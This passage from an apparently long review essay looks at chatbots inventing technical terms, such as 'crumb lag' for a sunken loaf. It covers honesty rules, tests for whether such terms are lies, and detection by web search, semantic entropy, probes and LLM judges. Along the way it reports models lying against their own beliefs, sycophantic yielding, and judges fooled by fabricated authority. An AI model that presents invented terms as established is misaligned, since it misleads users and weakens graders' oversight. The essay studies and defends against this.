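For most models, both scores rose as the puzzles got harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score is enough on its own, but they treat high values on both as strong evidence of deception. A simpler explanation is that a model may lose track of a long chain and assume it is complete. Its errors would then lean one way, and it would still get the short questions right, without trying to mislead anyone.

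### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, says Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes and never try to create a false impression, including through "deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature". Implicature is what a statement suggests without stating it. For example, using "differential crumb lag" without explanation suggests that bakers know the term. Claude should also be calibrated, which means conveying no more confidence than it has. The section on honesty doesn't mention terminology, but the rules on false impressions and calibration both apply to it.

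A fabricated term breaks the rule against false impressions only if Claude was trying to mislead, but a model can break the calibration rule by accident, for example by calling an effect well documented when it has no information about any documents.

The constitution also has exceptions that matter for invented words. Claude isn't lying if both sides know that a statement doesn't express Claude's own view, so it can make up baking jargon for a comic novel. It can also explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. By the same reasoning, it could explain phlogiston as eighteenth-century chemists understood it. A question about how to prevent crumb lag is different, because the baker may believe the term is real.

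Researchers and developers don't always mean the same thing by dishonesty. Some MASK prompts ask a model to write material that could mislead other people, and Ren and colleagues count a false claim in that material as a lie if the claim contradicts the model's belief. Askell and colleagues treat helping someone deceive others as a question of harm, separate from Claude's own honesty.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's guidance for its models around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Calling something "well-documented" would fail that standard if the model had no such documentation. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't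 yet fully meet the Spec.

An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) prohibits intentionally untrue statements and the deliberate withholding of information that would materially change the user's understanding, unless someone with the authority explicitly instructs otherwise. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Spec similar in philosophy and practice to the version it replaced. The older rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's thinking, though the wording of the rule against lying may have changed, since Mowshowitz devotes a section to it.

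One example in the older version comes close to the problem of unearned authority. Its rules allow an answer to say that "over 100" species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but not "127 species". An exact figure, like a technical name, can make a rough answer look like expert knowledge. But the same document ranks each answer as a whole, from confident and right at the top to confident and wrong at the bottom, so a correct explanation with a fabricated name might still get the top rank.

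### The argument for a separate category

The argument for treating fabricated terminology as an error of its own has five steps.

1. Presenting a term as established asserts that some community uses it.
2. That assertion can be false while the rest of the answer is true.
3. It gives readers a false reason to trust the answer.
4. Researchers can measure it separately from other errors.
5. It therefore deserves its own category.

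Using a new term without explanation isn't always a false claim that experts use it, since scientists often coin terms without saying so. "Bakers call this crumb lag" asserts that bakers use the term, but using "crumb lag" without attribution only suggests it, and readers may not draw that conclusion. In the Depathapy experiments, seeing the name didn't significantly increase people's belief that experts recognised the disorder. A scientist's colleagues can usually tell from the paper that a term is new, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often can't. A count of fabricated terms should therefore report explicit claims about usage separately from unattributed uses.

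An answer that falsely claims a term is in use can still be true in other respects if it also gives the explanation in plain words, as many answers do. If a chatbot writes that the dough rose for too long, that the gluten could no longer hold the gas, and that bakers call this crumb lag, everything before the last clause can be true. The word "actorive" also had something real to refer to. A philosopher might object that a sentence is neither true nor false if it depends on a word with no agreed meaning. This is right about "Your loaf sank because of crumb lag" if the chatbot adds nothing else.

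A fabricated term may seem to mislead people only if models have intentions. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that models produce plausible explanations from patterns in human writing, without checking them or representing whether they are true. Liang and colleagues reply that we can judge a model by its "effective" beliefs and intentions, meaning how it internally represents the facts and which outcomes it favours.

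The third step doesn't depend on either side being right. A broken fuel gauge has no intentions, but it still gives a driver a false reason to keep going. Common use of a term is normally some evidence that specialists have found the thing it describes worth naming, so a false claim of common use is false evidence. How far readers rely on such evidence is less certain, because the experiments on labels measured satisfaction rather than trust or action.

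Counting fabricated terms is difficult in practice because people may not agree on which terms are established. Liang and colleagues had 1,200 people judge whether answers contained the study's categories of bullshit, with ten people judging each combination of answer and category. Agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A count of fabricated terms with agreement that poor would be too unreliable to use.

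Usage should be easier to judge than empty rhetoric, because two checkers can look at the same textbooks and search results. They can still disagree about how much use is enough, and a raw percentage of agreement could hide this. For example, if two checkers each mark 20 of 2,000 terms as fabricated but none of the same ones, they agree on the other 1,960 terms, or 98%. Researchers should report how often checkers mark the same terms, or a score that corrects for chance. The fourth step holds if this agreement is high and fails if it stays low after checkers have seen the same evidence.

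Under the broad definition of confabulation, an invented term is a kind of hallucination, like an invented citation or software package. Critics could therefore object to treating it as a distinct failure, but a subcategory can be useful if its errors need their own check, as invented packages do. The check for a fabricated term is whether the field uses it, and one possible correction is to tell the reader that the term is new, neither of which would help with a wrong date.

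Counting fabricated terms separately would still add little if models that make fewer factual errors also fabricate fewer terms. MASK was useful because it showed that accuracy and honesty moved in opposite directions as models grew. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison between factual errors and fabricated terms, so for now the fifth step is a reasonable working assumption rather than an established result.

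### Three answers about the same loaf

The argument should apply only to answers that make a false claim about how a term is used. Suppose the dough did rise for too long.

| What the chatbot writes | Is the explanation true? | Is the claim about usage true? |
|---|---|---|
| "The dough rose for too long and the gluten couldn't hold the gas. Bakers call this crumb lag." | Yes | No |
| "Retrogradation, a change in the starch as bread cools, made your loaf sink." | No | Yes |
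| "The dough probably rose for too long. I'll call the dip crumb lag, so that we can compare it with your next loaf." | Yes | It makes no claim that bakers use the term |

The answer with the true explanation best tests whether the category is needed. A grader who checks only the cause of the sinking would give it full marks, and the baker could fix the next loaf. But bakers already call dough that has risen too long "overproofed". A baker who searches for "crumb lag" will find nothing, miss the plentiful advice on overproofing, and may wrongly conclude that the whole explanation was made up. The false claim about usage therefore does harm even when everything else in the answer is right.

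The answer about retrogradation does more harm to the next loaf because it sends the baker after the wrong cause, but it is still an ordinary factual error. The term is real and means roughly what the chatbot says, and only the claim that retrogradation made the loaf sink is false. The most harmful answers therefore aren't necessarily the ones with fabricated terms, and a model that never invents a term could still give terrible advice.

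The answer that marks "crumb lag" as new has neither fault, and the name saves the baker from describing the dip every time. But if the chatbot keeps using the term and the baker forwards only its last message to a friend, the friend won't see that the chatbot made it up. Whether a term counts as marked therefore depends on how much of the conversation the reader has seen. For a test, the fairest rule is probably to judge the term by everything the original user could see.

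### When a fabricated term would also be dishonest

A model could mislead readers with fabricated terms often enough that every error count should list them separately, without being dishonest. To show dishonesty, researchers would need evidence that the model presents a term as established despite having learned otherwise.

Models may sometimes have the right information. Jung and Gonen's models did better when asked directly whether a term existed, and the model that coined "actorive" gave the right answer when Rips asked about the word. By MASK's standard, what that model wrote differed from what it seemed to believe.

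However, a direct question may itself prompt doubt. Several of the models that Ejaz and colleagues tested rejected most of the correct definitions, so a "no" doesn't always reflect knowledge. Researchers would also have to ask about real but rare terms. The model might also have had the information but not used it when writing, just as someone who types "seperate" in a hurry, then spells the word correctly when asked, hasn't lied about the spelling.

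Repeated neutral questions in fresh conversations would at least narrow down the possibilities.

| The model's replies when asked whether bakers use "crumb lag" | What they suggest about an answer that presents it as established |
|---|---|
| Consistently yes | An honest mistake |
| Sometimes yes, sometimes no | More confidence than the model has grounds for |
| Consistently no | A contradiction, which could be a slip, indifference or a lie |

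The middle row would break Anthropic's calibration rule without any attempt to deceive. To tell a lie from a slip in the last row, researchers would need evidence that the false claim served some purpose. They could vary whether the model expects a reward for sounding expert, or whether the user appears able to check the term. Suppose the model presented invented terms as established more often when it expected a reward or the user seemed unable to check, while still replying "no" to the neutral questions. The case for dishonesty would then be much stronger, because a slip should not depend on either condition. Nobody appears to have run this test on terminology.

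Calling a model "dishonest" also affects whom people blame. Scientific American's article warns that treating chatbots as agents can shift responsibility away from the people who build and use them. Even if a model fabricates terms by accident, its developer still has to correct the fault.

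## How to detect fabricated terms and weaken their effect

A reader can often expose a fabricated term in a few minutes with a search engine. Checking every technical term in thousands of answers requires software, and the available methods tend either to miss fabricated terms that a model repeats consistently or to flag real but rare terms.

### Checking one term by hand

A careful check takes five steps.

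1. List the technical terms in the answer, including phrases built from ordinary words.
2. Search for each one in the field's own textbooks, papers and trade writing. Search for a rare term known to be real as well, to make sure that the search would find one.
3. Compare the meaning found there with the meaning in the answer.
4. Check whether the answer claims or implies that the field uses the term.
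5. Delete the term, along with any praise such as "well-documented", and see what explanation remains.

The table applies these steps to the answer "Your loaf sank because of differential crumb lag, a well-documented effect in which the centre of a loaf fails to hold its height."

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| List the terms | "Differential crumb lag", which contains the bakers' word "crumb" |
| Search | Bakers write about crumb, but not about crumb lag |
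| Compare meanings | "Crumb" has its usual meaning, and the whole phrase has no other meaning to compare |
| Look for a claim about usage | "Well-documented" implies that bakers know the effect |
| Delete the term | "Your loaf sank because of an effect in which the centre of a loaf fails to hold its height", which is circular |

Searching for the term shows whether it is fabricated, and deleting it shows whether the answer explains anything without it. An answer can fail the first test and pass the second. For example, a chatbot might correctly explain that the dough rose for too long but add that bakers call this "crumb lag", a made-up term.

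Deleting a real term can make a correct explanation look empty. "Your loaf sank because the dough was overproofed" may be correct, but it explains nothing without "overproofed". A fairer test is to replace the term with its definition from an outside source, which here gives "because the dough had risen for too long". The only definition of "crumb lag" comes from the chatbot, and it refers back to the sunken loaf that the term is supposed to explain.

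### Automated searches, and nonsense that a search will find

Software can do the search. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 pick out the names, dates and citations in long answers, look each one up on the web and label it as supported or not. To test this method, they planted 904 errors in passages paraphrased from Wikipedia. The model found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Technical terms may be harder to verify than dates.

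Jung and Gonen observed that chatbots which search the web before answering are often better at rejecting terms that don't exist, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect searching to help less with rare terms, with languages that have less text online, and in places such as hospitals where privacy rules may prevent a search.

A search can also return results for a nonsense term. There is no laboratory technique called "vegetative electron microscopy", although the name resembles a real one, scanning electron microscopy. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two unrelated accidents. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase also appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "scanning"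 and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

Language models had also learned the nonsense phrase. Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the old papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snippets from the original source easily elicit the phrase, so this test doesn't show how often chatbots use it in ordinary answers.

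When Retraction Watch (2025) asked Elsevier about a 2024 paper that used the phrase, a spokesperson defended it, saying the journal's editor had accepted it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". This reading was hard to believe because the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

Comparing meanings works better than counting search results, which would have let this term pass. Ignoring everything published since ChatGPT's release would not have helped, because the phrase was already in print in 2017. A checker who looked for a description of the technique, not just the phrase, should have found none. When another publisher, MDPI, corrected one of the papers, it simply changed "vegetative" to "scanning".

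Once someone has identified such a phrase, software can easily find it. According to Retraction Watch, the Problematic Paper Screener searches 130 million articles a week for known warning signs, which now include this phrase, but it can't catch a term that a chatbot has just made up.

### Asking the model again

Some methods need no outside source. If a model is guessing, it may guess differently each time, so software can ask the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) did this with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning so that two wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the score is

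Semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the question is what bakers call a loaf that sinks in the middle, and a model answers it ten times.

| The model's ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different terms | 2.30 |
| "Crumb lag" five times, "oven slump" three times, "core drop" twice | 1.03 |
| "Crumb lag" ten times | 0 |

The method misses the case in the last row because its score compares a model's answers only with one another, not with the facts. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains this limitation with the example of five identical wrong answers.

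*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that all ten answers from a small model, Llama 3 8B, were identical for about 12% of the questions it got wrong.

Newer models can be harder to catch this way. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on seven sets of questions in *From Tokens to Semantics*. Depending on the set, between 39% and 99% of the wrong answers scored zero because all the repeated answers fell into one group. When comparing a wrong answer with a right one from GPT-5.4, the method gave the wrong answer the higher score 48–62% of the time. On four of the seven sets, it was practically at chance, which is 50%.

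Crude grouping explains part of this failure. When Pawar and colleagues measured how similar the answers were instead of sorting them into groups, the figure for GPT-5.4 rose from 49% to 75% on a set of financial summaries full of easily confused names. The grouping had ignored differences between the repeated answers. It could also hide differences in terminology. If a model always writes that the dough rose for too long, but calls this "crumb lag" in one answer and "oven slump" in the next, software may group the answers together because they seem to mean the same thing. Asking about the name separately would be safer.

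In a long answer, a false claim that follows another may be harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that a false claim made the next claim 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be false, depending on model size. Semantic entropy was also 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another than for the first in a run. The models were small, and the claims were not specifically about terminology. But a chatbot that has just written "crumb lag" may well go on to describe its causes and cures, and those sentences could have lower entropy, and so look more reliable, than the one that introduced the term.

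Rewording the question is a useful addition to repeating it. Kim and colleagues argue that if an equivalent wording produces the right answer, the model already had the knowledge it needed. A term that appears in the answer to every rewording could still be either real or a consistent mistake.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers as the model writes. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations, using the labels from their web searches. For each token, the basic version multiplies the internal numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to something invented. A name's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

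The probes did much better than semantic entropy on long answers. With Llama 3.3 70B and a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine details, the best probe caught 72% of the invented ones, while semantic entropy caught 39%. The probe also adds very little computation because it runs while the model is writing. A probe on one model could check text from another almost as well, so an outsider could use an open model to check a closed chatbot's answers.

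Probes have trouble with rare terms, partly because of how the researchers labelled the training data. They counted a detail as invented if the web search found too little information about it. A probe trained on technical terms in the same way would learn to flag real terms that hardly anyone writes about.

Models' behaviour suggests that they confuse invented concepts with rare ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer questions about invented, rare and common concepts. The rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with those for rare ones (0.76) and only weakly with those for common ones (0.32). If a model responds to a real but rare term like "retrogradation" much as it does to an invented one like "crumb lag", a probe may not reliably distinguish them.

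Probes can also miss a false explanation made entirely of real terms, because the error is in how the answer connects them. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't consider their probes reliable enough for practical use. They made a model stop answering whenever the probe's score was too high, but reducing errors meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

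### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if fabricated terms are uncommon. Suppose 40 of 1,000 technical terms are fabricated, which is close to the rate at which Churilov's models invented package names. A check that catches 90% of the fabricated terms finds 36. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 960 real terms, it adds 48 false alarms, so only 36 of its 84 flags, or 43%, are correct.

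The table shows the same calculation using the error rates Obeso and colleagues measured, on the generous assumption that they would also hold for technical terms.

| Check | Fabricated terms flagged | Real terms flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| Best probe: catches about 70%, wrongly flags 10% | 28 | 96 | 23% |
| Automated web search: catches 81%, wrongly flags 16% | 32 | 152 | 17% |

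The result depends heavily on how common fabricated terms are. If only 10 in 1,000 were fabricated, the check in the top row would be right about 15% of the time.

Such a check is still useful for deciding which terms to look up. In the original example, a person would have to search for 84 terms instead of 1,000 and would miss only four fabricated ones. A second automated check could remove many of the false alarms, but only if it made different mistakes from the first. A web search and a probe, for example, might both wrongly flag the same rare term.

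How the software treats flagged terms matters as much as its error rates. If it deleted every flagged term, it would remove 48 real ones, probably including rare terms that readers most need to look something up. Adding a note that the software couldn't find the term in use would do less harm when the term turned out to be real.

### Whether model judges fall for technical wording

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, but this would be a poor safeguard if technical wording also raised the grader's scores. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that model judges may give higher scores to needlessly elaborate answers and to answers that cite authorities, even irrelevant or fabricated ones.

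The most direct evidence on vocabulary suggests that its effect depends on who seems to be speaking. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, asked six models to rate the credibility of meaningless statements on a seven-point scale. The statements used either New Age or physics vocabulary and were attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. Each model answered both as itself and as a survey participant, which gave 12 comparisons for each speaker. Physics vocabulary raised the scientist's rating in ten of the 12, by at most 0.89 points. It lowered the spiritual leader's rating in all 12, by 0.40 to 4.60 points.

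Whether technical words affected the models' judgments therefore depended on context. But the study used only two statements of each type, and it compared physics vocabulary with New Age language, not with plain English. A judge grading an explanation of a sunken loaf usually has no named speaker to consider, so its judgments could differ.

Models can also give up a correct answer when someone argues against it with technical-sounding nonsense. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a test called LoFa from 1,952 factual questions. They kept only the cases where a model knew the answer and didn't accept a false claim presented without an argument, then gave the model up to three misleading arguments for that claim. Another model made up facts for these arguments. For example, to support the claim that silicon, not oxygen, is the most abundant element in the Earth's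 crust, it invented a "Granite Analysis Project" that had used "advanced isotopic tracking".

On one of the four sets of questions, GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority only 39% of the time, compared with 77% for circular arguments. On the other three sets, it resisted appeals to authority 71% to 79% of the time. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most of the fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points, but lowered it by about 2 points for appeals to authority.

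These results justify testing whether jargon fools judges, but they don't prove that it does. The models are old, and Shen and colleagues didn't test plain-language versions of the same arguments. GPT-4 was also defending its own answer in a conversation, where a model may give way out of sycophancy. A judge comparing two written answers has no user arguing with it.

A better test would give judges pairs of answers. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) does this for fake citations. One pair contrasts a plain, correct answer about charging a phone past 100% with a false one that begins "In their 2021 paper, Sokolov et al. documented". To test terminology, researchers could write two identical explanations of the sunken loaf, then add "which bakers call crumb lag" to one. The answer with the invented term should never score higher. If it did, developers could retrain the judge, as Bharadwaj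 and colleagues did with preference models, or remove unverified terms before grading.

### What readers can do

A chatbot is more likely to spot an invented term when asked whether it exists ("Do bakers use the term 'crumb lag'?") than when asked what it means ("What is crumb lag?"). The six models that Jung and Gonen tested most widely treated non-existent terms and names as real 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed. For technical terms alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 35% to under 3%.

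The answer still needs checking, because some models also reject real terms, and a model that correctly rejects a term may still make something else up. Jung and Gonen examined 64 answers in which models had declined to explain a non-existent concept and found that 11 contained false information about related concepts.

Asking for a source helps only if the reader opens it, because a chatbot can invent a source too. The reader should look for a passage that explains the term and doesn't just use it, since "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in real journals although no one had described such a technique. Checking a source takes more effort than asking a follow-up question, but it is the only one of these measures that doesn't rely on the chatbot or on what the reader already knows.

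A question about the mechanism, such as how crumb lag makes the centre sink, tests the explanation instead of the name. Readers should try to answer it themselves before asking the chatbot, which may invent more. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon appealed less to people after they had tried to answer such a question, but readers can't learn from trying whether bakers use the term.

General warnings seem to be the least effective method, though they require the least effort from readers. In a German experiment published in 2026, 508 people read a conversation in which a chatbot discussed nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be unreliable. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It slightly lowered their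 ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

Many people may not have taken in the warning, since 55% failed a question about what they had been told about the data sources. But the results were similar among those who answered it correctly, and the experiment was probably large enough to detect a moderate effect. However, everything the chatbot wrote was true, so the study can't show whether a disclaimer helps people reject a false explanation. It also measured people's ratings rather than their behavior.

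The researchers suggest that the disclaimer may have been too general and that future studies should try flagging specific information. For an invented term, a warning such as "We could not find 'crumb lag' in any baking source" would tell readers which words to doubt and why. Such warnings would depend on an automated check, and readers might learn to ignore them if more than half were about real terms.
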